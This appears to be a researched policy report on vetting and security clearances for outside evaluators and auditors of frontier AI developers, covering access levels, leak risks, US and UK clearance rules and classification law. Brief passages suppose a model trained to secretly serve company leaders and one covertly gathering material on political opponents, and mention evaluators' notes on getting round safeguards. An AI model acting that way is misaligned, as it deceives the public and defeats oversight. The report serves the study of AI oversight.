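# Security clearances and personnel vetting for external overseers of AI companies

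## Who checks AI companies from outside, and why vet them?

External oversight of an AI company means that people who do not work for it examine its models, security or conduct. It matters most at the frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of others. Much of the information outsiders need to judge such a company is secret, so somebody has to decide which outsiders can see it. Vetting is any check on whether a person can be trusted with that access, from a phone call to a former employer to a government investigation. The strictest common form ends in a security clearance, a government's decision that a person is eligible to see information it has formally marked as secret.

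Publishing more would not solve the problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that many details bearing on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and that companies in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves. Anthropic, writing as a developer in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), says that some safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both favor having outsiders study the confidential material and publish conclusions about it. Companies already have similar arrangements with financial auditors and with specialists who break into a client's network to find its weak points.

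### The overseers

An evaluator tests models or assesses their risks, usually with the developer's consent. An auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard. An inspector acts under a law or treaty and doesn't need the developer's consent. Most outsiders who now see confidential material at a frontier developer are evaluators. They work under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and Brundage and colleagues note that the developer can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work and what is published.

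Among the nonprofits, METR studies how far models can act on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, and since October it has had employee-like access at Anthropic. SecureBio works on biological risk. Its Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols. The test is hard enough that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Few people can write or grade such questions, so a vetting rule that excludes even some of them shrinks an already small pool. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reported in July that SecureBio had also published principles for assessing models while staying independent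 of their developers.

Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is the commercial example. Its staff will be embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they will observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk to employees directly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. No standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. The funding is also awkward because, as Stanciuc noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture itself while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

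Governments have their own bodies for checking AI companies. The American one, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now goes by CAISSI, after an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). It belongs to the executive branch, so its independence is open to question. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before their release, sometimes in very little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute and the nonprofit Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, which makes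 it more like an inspector than the British institute is. The code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators, and for at least 20 business days in most evaluations.

### What they may see, and what a leak would do

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view and lets the evaluator retrain the model. With deeper access, an evaluator misses fewer dangerous capabilities but could leak more. Evaluators also see documents and hear things from staff, so for vetting it helps to rank the secrets themselves, from least to most sensitive.

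1. Test access to a model. If the model is already public and its ordinary safeguards are on, a stolen login gives a thief little that a paying customer lacks. The stakes rise when the developer turns off its filters for the test, or supplies a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A malicious evaluator could use such a version to plan a cyberattack. The evaluator's own notes on how to get round the safeguards would be useful to an attacker as well.

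2. Unreleased models. Evaluators want these because a test after release comes too late to influence the release. A leak here tells competitors what is coming and when. A thief who gains working access holds a capability for which nobody else has yet prepared a defence.

3. Internal risk reports. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of the document in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records. The material behind a developer's risk assessments can include transcripts of attempts to break a model, weaknesses in its safeguards and information about specific pathogens. In the wrong hands it would serve as a guide to what the safeguards miss.

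4. Training methods. These cover how a developer chooses and filters its data, how it generates synthetic data and how it trains for safety. A rival company or state that learned the recipe could build a comparable model without stealing one. No file needs to move, either. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who review several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Some secrets also seep out through the tests: from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, an evaluator can work out details of its size and architecture.

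5. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model on their own machines, beyond the developer's monitoring, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. The developer can cancel a stolen password, but it cannot call back a copy. Evaluators seldom need a copy, since the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let them work through an interface or on site. Even then, white-box access makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model and, at the extreme, the weights.

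This ranking is rough. A risk report that revealed a working method for defeating a bioweapons filter might do more harm in a month than a leaked training recipe does in a year. The ranking is also harder to apply to embedded evaluators, because one person may see several of these things in a week, along with much that nobody wrote down.

Charnock and colleagues list personnel screening as one of several protections, alongside on-site reading rooms, escorts, non-disclosure agreements, logs of who opened what, and accounts that expire automatically. The technical measures work best for things a computer can withhold, such as model weights. They do much less to protect what a person has read and remembers. So the case for vetting people is arguably strongest for risk reports and training methods, even though weights are a more valuable target.

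### Two dangers that pull against each other

An overseer may leak secrets through carelessness, steal them for money or out of conviction, or pass them to a foreign intelligence service that has recruited them. Evaluators are already targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later someone systematically probed METR's public-facing infrastructure. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. Both attacks came from outside, so no background check on METR's staff would have stopped them, and they are not evidence about whether evaluators are disloyal. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by third parties unlikely and think that safeguards from other industries can probably contain the risk. That may be too optimistic for the highest levels of access, because a foreign service has more to gain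 from the weights of a frontier model than from most of what an ordinary company auditor sees.

The other danger comes from the people who run the company. A developer's strongest model exists first inside the company, where a small group decides what to do with it. Its leaders could use the model to attack a competitor's network, or train it to secretly serve them after its release. They could also keep quiet about a hazard that would delay a launch. Customers would not see any of this. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if it never reaches an outside user, and they want audits to cover internal use and how a company makes safety decisions.

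METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows what access can achieve. In February 2026, Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's reviewers, who had seen non-public material, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. The disagreement was about evidence, and nobody accused Anthropic of misuse. But outsiders who lack the access to challenge a company's evidence have little hope of catching deliberate misuse.

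Vetting that keeps out spies can also make outside oversight less likely to expose abuses by company and government leaders. Suppose a developer sells to its own government's security agencies, and its chief executive and a senior official agree to have a model secretly gather material on their political opponents. Four evaluators are available who are skilled enough to notice. One is a foreign national, one has publicly criticised the company and the agencies, and one has lived in so many countries that a background investigation would take a year. The fourth is a former intelligence officer with a current clearance, and is the only one admitted under a rule that requires clearances. The rule may have worked well against espionage, because the fourth evaluator is probably the least likely to be a foreign agent. However, that evaluator's livelihood depends on a clearance that the government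 can withdraw, and one of that government's officials is part of the scheme.

Removing vetting would not save outside oversight. A single serious theft by an evaluator would give every developer a reason, and an excuse, to shut outsiders out, leaving none to notice problems. Good vetting can also give evaluators more access: Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers might reserve their most hazardous reports for evaluators with strong security.

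Checks for independence are separate from checks for secrecy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry, and Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. These rules cover ties to the developer, while a clearance investigation covers ties to foreign powers, among other things, so neither would detect the former officer's dependence on their own government.

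### The White House accord

This was a fairly specialised worry until 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The document is two pages long, and one of those pages is signatures (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

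The companies promise four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that the company fixes any problems
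- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and accepted that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. For now, the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

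The clause on external auditors is narrow. The auditor examines whether the company's controls work, not what its leaders do with the models. The findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and neither account of the terms mentions a duty to publish them.

The accord describes the auditors only as "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the published summaries of the accord support this criticism. They also don't mention background checks, clearances or nationality.

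The companies agreed to deadlines when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. (Reports of that meeting list Musk's company as SpaceX.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying they would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. Each company should also have an internal safety team and a published roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

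Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and his office also sets US policy on security clearances. But the reported commitments include no clearance requirement, and the companies gave themselves 28 days to find their auditors. Unless the task force adds a rule, each of the six companies will decide which auditors to let in and what to check about them first.

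## How does a government security clearance work?

If a developer admitted only auditors who hold a security clearance, it would leave much of the choice of auditors to the state. In the United States, two documents set most of the rules for clearances. *Executive Order 12968*, published in the Federal Register in 1995 and since amended, sets the eligibility rules for access to classified (formally secret) information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, in force since June 2017 and usually called SEAD 4, contain the criteria for deciding each case.

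Suppose a virologist tests AI models for biological risk at a nonprofit, and a US federal agency wants her help with a classified study of how such models might speed up a foreign weapons programme. She was born in Canada, became a US citizen at 25 and has a brother who teaches in Shanghai.

### Finding a sponsor

The virologist can't apply for a clearance on her own. She needs a sponsor, either a federal agency or a contractor that already holds a clearance as an organisation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2016), clearances are for people who work for the federal government, directly or through a contractor, and whose work requires classified material. The executive order requires agencies to keep the number of eligible people to a minimum and prohibits them from requesting more access than the work needs. If someone needs eligibility only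 for a single project, the agency must also set a date or event at which it expires. If a developer hired the virologist to study its own unclassified secrets, that job would not qualify her for sponsorship.

She must also be a US citizen. The order allows exceptions for foreign nationals with special expertise, but they get only limited access for a specific project.

Clearances have three levels, ranked by the harm a leak could do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A Top Secret clearance also covers the lower levels. Further controls apply to sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods, and to special access programmes, which protect particular projects. The Energy Department has its own clearances for nuclear secrets, called L and Q. *Personnel Security Clearances*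 (2025), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that Confidential, Secret and L require a moderate investigation, while Top Secret, compartmented information and Q require the most thorough one. The virologist's study draws on intelligence about foreign laboratories, so she needs Top Secret and compartmented access.

### From the form to the first secret

She starts with a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86. It covers about ten years of homes, jobs and schools, along with relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and arrests. The government has begun to replace it with a simpler form, but had collected only a few hundred of those by the end of June 2026. Officials at most of the agencies GAO studied said people take three to ten days to fill in the application. A deliberate omission can disqualify her even if the fact she hid would not have. She must also consent to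 let investigators see her bank, credit and foreign travel records while she has access to classified information and for three years afterwards. They can use that consent only in certain circumstances, such as when she has unexplained wealth.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations. For a Top Secret case, investigators check police, credit, employment and education records, interview the applicant, and talk to people who know her. Some agencies add a polygraph test.

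About 80% of people start work before their investigation ends, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data. The report comes from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of reforming federal vetting. An agency allows these early starts by making a preliminary decision based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick record checks. This lets a person begin a job but isn't the final decision on access to secrets.

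An adjudicator, usually also at DCSA, then reads the file and decides. SEAD 4 calls for a judgment of the "whole person", which means weighing how serious and how recent any problem is, how old the applicant was at the time, and whether someone could use it to put pressure on her. To approve her, the adjudicator must find that her access is "clearly consistent" with national security. Any doubt counts against her, and the government doesn't have to prove that she is a risk. The adjudicator can also grant eligibility with conditions, such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements.

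If the government grants the clearance, she signs a nondisclosure agreement that binds her for life unless the government releases her from it. This could be a problem for someone whose job is to publish findings about risk.

Even a person with a clearance may see only what she needs to know. The executive order leaves this decision to whoever lawfully holds the information, who must check that she is eligible and that a particular task requires the material, and should challenge a request that looks unfounded. This works well for keeping out curious colleagues but less well for oversight, because the people who hold the evidence may be the ones under examination. They can let a cleared overseer into the building and still dispute that she needs a given file.

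The checks continue for as long as a person is eligible. The government used to reinvestigate people every few years, but DCSA retired that system at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Under continuous vetting, computers keep searching criminal, financial and other records, and an alert sends a person's case back to an official. People in sensitive positions must also report certain events, such as foreign travel. Even an alert that proves harmless can cause trouble. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site and trade publication for people with clearances, contractors complain that an open alert can stop an employee from moving to a new project and that nobody can tell them when officials will resolve it.

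### How long it takes and how many people have one

Official average processing times for clearances vary widely, depending on whom they count. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 85 days for the Secret tier and 148 for the Top Secret tier in January to March 2026, against targets of 40 and 75. It projected 82 and 146 days for the following quarter. These figures all exclude the slowest tenth of cases.

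Contractors wait much longer. The latest DCSA figures, as ClearanceJobs reports them, cover every contractor case:

| | Opening the case | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

Counting the slowest cases explains part of the gap. Another part comes from military recruits, who make up a very large share of the government-wide figures, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026). An outside evaluator would probably get a clearance through a contractor, so eight months is the better estimate for the virologist.

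Older statistics on processing time may be unreliable. GAO checked 42 figures from 2024 and found 36 inaccurate. Most of the errors came from a faulty DCSA method that made the process look faster than it was from 2020 to 2024. DCSA has since corrected the method.

If processing took anywhere near the average time, nobody could get a new clearance within the companies' 28-day deadline for hiring auditors under the White House accord. Transferring an existing clearance is faster, taking about two days within the War Department (formerly Defense). A company that required clearances by 31 December would in practice have to choose people who already had them.

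GAO counted about 5.4 million people eligible for a clearance on 1 October 2022, including some who hold sensitive jobs without seeing classified information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) gives a more detailed count for October 2019, when 4,243,937 people were eligible. Of these, 2,949,756 had current access to classified information, and 1,384,060 were eligible at Top Secret. By early fiscal year 2026, the War Department's population alone included roughly 5.5 million eligible people, but only 2.2 to 2.4 million had access, according to ClearanceJobs. Millions of people therefore have a clearance they aren't using. None of these counts show how many of them could evaluate a frontier model.

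### The guidelines, applied to an AI evaluator

SEAD 4 has 13 guidelines: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. Each guideline lists facts that may disqualify a person and facts that may ease the concern.

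Under the directive, there is "no positive test" for allegiance, so adjudicators look for warning signs, such as support for espionage or sabotage, or sympathy with groups that use violence or other illegal means to influence the government. Harsh criticism of the government's AI policy isn't a listed sign, but an evaluator's membership in a protest group that illegally blocks a federal building to demand a halt to AI development could count. If the group blocks a developer's office to shame the developer, the allegiance guideline arguably doesn't apply, though an arrest would still be considered under the criminal conduct guideline.

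Foreign influence is probably the guideline that causes problems for the most AI evaluators, because the field is so international. Adjudicators worry that someone abroad could persuade or pressure the applicant into giving up secrets. They will look closely at the virologist's brother in Shanghai, and they might do the same for a co-author in Beijing or a large stake in a foreign start-up. None of these ties is automatically disqualifying. Adjudicators consider which country is involved, how close the relationship is and what the relative does for a living, and they count deep roots in the United States in the applicant's favour. Any remaining doubt still counts against the virologist, even though she has little control over where her brother works.

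Her Canadian citizenship is less of a problem. The guideline on foreign preference concerns people who act as if they favoured another country, and dual citizenship alone doesn't disqualify anyone. The guideline was stricter before 2017, and ClearanceJobs (2017) described its change as the only major one in that year's revision. The virologist could still get into trouble for hiding her Canadian passport or using it to enter the United States. So could an American evaluator who had taken a job at the UK AI Security Institute or the EU AI Office, since the guideline lists working for a foreign government as a concern. An adjudicator would probably forgive a year in London, because ties to a country that poses little risk count as a mitigating fact. But the applicant would still have to explain the job as a possible weakness, even though an AI company would see it as excellent experience.

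The financial guideline covers unpaid debts, unfiled taxes, gambling and unexplained wealth. Someone who is desperate for money may sell secrets, and unexplained wealth may come from having already sold them. A student loan doesn't count against the virologist if she repays it on time, and neither does wealth that she can show came from a legal source.

The guideline on outside activities is the one least suited to people whose job is to inform the public. One of its listed concerns is work, paid or unpaid, for any organisation that analyses or publishes material on defence, foreign affairs or "protected technology". Read literally, that covers most think tanks and perhaps several AI evaluators. The test is whether the work conflicts with the duty to keep secrets, and a security office can decide that it doesn't. If the office finds a conflict, the evaluator may have to give up the outside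 work to keep the clearance.

Under other guidelines, officials can hold it against an applicant that she broke a client's confidence or leaked proprietary information, so the process gives some indication of how she would treat a company's secrets. They could also hold it against a former AI employee that he gave internal documents to a journalist to expose a danger. Drug use is a particular problem for applicants in California, where several frontier developers are based and cannabis is legal under state law. Federal law bars agencies from clearing current unlawful users of a controlled substance, with no waiver, though past use is easier to excuse.

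### Refusal and appeal

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a naval base in Washington State that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of past convictions, some of which he had not disclosed, and earlier problems with alcohol. He lost his job because every post at the base required a clearance. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal could not review the substance of the Navy's decision to refuse the clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that nobody has a "right" to a clearance. He reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about how someone will behave, and that outsiders without the necessary expertise should not second-guess it.

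Courts have followed Egan ever since and rarely examine whether a refusal was correct. They may consider whether an agency broke its own procedures, and in some cases whether it violated the Constitution. Even a judge who agreed that the virologist's brother posed no danger normally could not order a clearance for her. Courts show the same deference when a revocation looks political.

She can appeal within the executive branch. A contractor's employee first receives a "statement of reasons", which sets out the concerns guideline by guideline. She can answer in writing and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, where she can bring a lawyer and call witnesses. A Department of Defense (2017) decision shows that an appeal can succeed. The applicant had received a statement of reasons about foreign influence connected with Afghanistan, answered it and requested a hearing, and the judge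 granted eligibility. That case concerned access to sensitive information, not a full clearance, but it went through the same review system.

Government employees usually get a weaker form of appeal. They receive a written explanation, can reply with a lawyer's help and can appeal to a panel appointed by the head of the agency. The executive branch makes the final decision in both cases. Either kind of appeal also requires a sponsor. If the contractor withdraws the virologist's name because it can't wait any longer, her case normally ends without a ruling or a chance for her to resolve the concern.

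### The British levels

The United Kingdom also requires an employer to sponsor the applicant. The main differences are that it has more clearance levels at the lower end and relies more on how long someone has lived in the country than on citizenship.

| Level | What it is for | Main checks | Usual residence in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Ordinary government work, with occasional access to SECRET material | Identity, right to work, recent jobs, unspent convictions | No fixed period |
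| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Work near people, places or information that terrorists might target | Adds fuller criminal records and the files of MI5, the domestic security service | 3 years |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular, unsupervised access to SECRET material | Adds a credit check | 5 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material | Adds a full review of finances, a long interview and conversations with referees | 10 years |

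BPSS is technically a pre-employment check, not a clearance. The residence periods exist because officials need records they can search, though departments have some discretion to accept shorter periods. As a result, a British citizen who has spent the past four years at Stanford may find it harder to get SC than a Canadian who has lived in London for six years. No single citizenship rule covers all the levels, but the civil service reserves some sensitive posts for British nationals. People already in post can appeal a refusal to an independent panel after going through their employer's own process, but new recruits can't.

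The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests unreleased frontier models, has been willing to hire some staff on little more than an ordinary background check. Its job advertisements in 2025 required a criminal record check and BPSS, and expressed a strong preference for people eligible for CTC. Some roles required a higher level. The institute also encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet the standard nationality requirements. These requirements don't prove that a basic check is enough, because many staff may hold more than the minimum and the institute can keep the most sensitive work for them. But they do suggest that the British government, which knows its own vetting system well, didn't regard SC or DV as the default requirement for AI evaluation work.

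### What a clearance leaves untested

None of the 13 guidelines concerns technical skill. An adjudicator who has never used a language model could handle the virologist's case, because the file would contain no questions about virology or AI. The executive order separates eligibility for access to secrets from suitability for a job. The employer has to find out whether she can spot a badly designed test, or notice that a developer has left the worst results out of a report.

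A clearance also doesn't establish that an overseer is independent of the company she examines. If she used to work for the developer and still owns $2 million of its shares, the financial guideline gives an adjudicator no reason to object, since the money has a legal and obvious source. SEAD 4 uses the term "conflict of interest" mainly for foreign ties and for outside work that could lead someone to disclose secrets. People with access to the most sensitive categories of information may have to file financial disclosure reports covering themselves, their spouses and their dependent children, so an official might well see the shares listed. But that official would be looking for signs of bribery or espionage, and could still approve her clearance.

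## Does a clearance fit a private company's secrets?

A security clearance covers government secrets, but most of an AI developer's secrets belong to the developer. Suppose the virologist gets her Top Secret clearance and asks Anthropic for an unpublished risk report. The clearance gives her no right to see it, so Anthropic can refuse. Anthropic can also show the same report to a colleague who was denied a clearance.

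The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for most classified information in the United States. An official can classify something only if four conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify.
- The government owns the information, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, which include "cryptology" and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
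- The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that could reasonably follow from a leak.

The weights of a frontier model could easily meet the last two conditions, but they usually fail the second because a private company trained the model with its own money for its own customers. An agency that borrowed a copy for testing probably still wouldn't have "control" of the weights, since the order ties that word to the agency where the information originated. The agency can, however, classify its own test results. Officials can't classify basic research that has no clear link to national security, and they can't use classification to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

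Weights and training methods are normally trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Written Description (2025), a blog on intellectual property law, says that weights "potentially" qualify and notes that AI companies treat them as if they do. The legal definition covers much more than weights and algorithms, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. The owner protects trade secrets with contracts and lawsuits, and decides who sees them. Export rules limit the owner's freedom to share them with some foreign nationals, but the decision does not depend on a security clearance.

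### The nuclear exception

By contrast, Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, some nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment anyone creates it. The government doesn't have to own the information or even know that it exists. The rule also covers a bomb design that a student works out from library books. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, more or less did that, and the government classified the result.

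The best-known court case began in 1979, when the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before, and a judge temporarily blocked it. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed similar material.

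A language model trained on public physics could combine facts in the same way. Zhang and Henderson think its answers could then count as restricted data. If anyone can download the model, the weights themselves might count too, because nobody can reliably filter its output. They are extrapolating from one preliminary ruling that doesn't bind other courts. The criminal penalties require intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe someone will use the information to do so, and ordinary safety testing would rarely involve either. But the attorney general can ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens, so a developer might have to withhold some of the model's answers from its own evaluators.

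No equivalent law covers biology, hacking or the training of AI models. The Invention Secrecy Act comes closest. It lets officials impose secrecy on a private patent application, but a company can avoid that by not applying.

### Where classified information does enter AI oversight

One place where a clearance fits is the government's own testing of AI models. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

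The order also sets up a voluntary scheme for testing these models early. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

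The order sets conditions on government access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and "insider-risk". The insiders here are government personnel with access to the company's secrets. Many of them presumably hold clearances, so the drafters seem not to have considered a clearance sufficient protection. The order doesn't specify what more an agency must do. A developer could reasonably ask for a short list of named testers and a log of everything they open.

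The nondisclosure terms also matter. JD Supra's *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* warns companies not to assume that an agency will protect their confidential information unless they have an explicit assurance or a statute that covers it. Even if all its staff are trustworthy, an agency could have to release a company's document under freedom of information law.

The scheme may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and compares the process to "a secret regulatory regime", though VandeHei considers it sensible. Without a clearance, an outside evaluator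 can test the same model but can't study the classified benchmark or check whether the NSA set its threshold correctly. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the agencies.

Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge also involves classified information. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. A private evaluator can ask a model how to build a nuclear bomb but may have no lawful way to check the answer, because the people who know whether it is right can't tell anyone who lacks the proper clearance. There is little reason to object to a clearance requirement when the work depends on classified information.

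### The dispute over cryptography

Some recent discoveries are harder to classify. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said the findings posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

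The NSA is considering going much further, according to two anonymous sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News. People in the AI industry would need US clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant findings first. The sources say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the NSA's request. VandeHei is less certain that all three did, and reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work.

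Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information about cryptology, but only if it meets the ownership condition. The NSA can classify its own analysis of the weaknesses, but a proof that OpenAI's model found on OpenAI's computers doesn't become government information just because OpenAI reported it. Agencies also aren't supposed to clear people who have no need for classified material. To put the rule into effect, the NSA would probably have to put the research under contract, get a new law or persuade the companies to go along.

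The companies might well agree. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that encryption is a special case because the government has a strong interest in it, and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". He has a point, because a method for breaking widely used encryption could expose banks, hospitals and the government's own communications, and a company can't easily judge how far foreign spies have got with the same problem.

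The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail, because foreign AI companies can do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of the anonymous sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to read their own work if it is classified.

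Classification would also weaken outside oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on cryptography. An evaluator checking those safeguards would need to know something about the attacks. If that knowledge became classified, only cryptographers with clearances could test the safeguards properly, and they might not be free to report what they found.

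### The case for clearances

Some security researchers want to bring parts of the clearance system into AI companies anyway. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for this in *AI Security Priorities*. They work at the security firm Irregular, the research institute RAND and several other organisations, and they consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Irregular sells testing and auditing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that the firm could profit from several of the recommendations, though vetting isn't among those it lists. The proposal concerns companies' employees and contractors, but much of the reasoning also applies to overseers, because an embedded evaluator with similar access poses a similar risk.

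Governments can find out things that employers can't. Gekker and colleagues point out that a commercial background check typically covers only criminal records and past jobs. An AI company can't normally ask an intelligence agency whether an applicant's business partner is a known foreign spy. They mention North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. A careful in-person identity check might have caught many of the North Korean impostors, so those cases are weaker evidence for clearances than they look.

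Clearances also give people access to intelligence on threats. An auditor may have to judge whether a developer's defences would stop Chinese state hackers. Without classified reports on what those hackers can do, the auditor is partly guessing. This is probably the best argument for clearing some overseers. Gekker and colleagues suggest having the NSA's AI Security Center pass on unclassified information about foreign states' methods. That would be only a partial substitute, because an agency will usually hold back details that would reveal how it got its information.

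The argument from criminal penalties is weaker. A person who lies on the clearance form can go to prison, which gives the investigation some force. But someone who sells a company's weights faces broadly the same trade-secret charges with or without a clearance. Although the Google engineer's conviction shows that those charges can succeed, the main federal offences require an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, so they may not cover a careless leak. Espionage law can cover some careless leaks of defence secrets. Clearing more people wouldn't extend comparable penalties to weights; Congress would have to change the weights' legal status.

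Finally, all the developers could accept the same standard. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord invented its own check, an evaluator who worked with all of them would have to pass six. With a shared clearance, one investigation would be enough, and a developer would find it harder to reject a troublesome evaluator on vague security grounds. The companies would have to agree to this, though, because a clearance doesn't oblige a private company to admit anyone.

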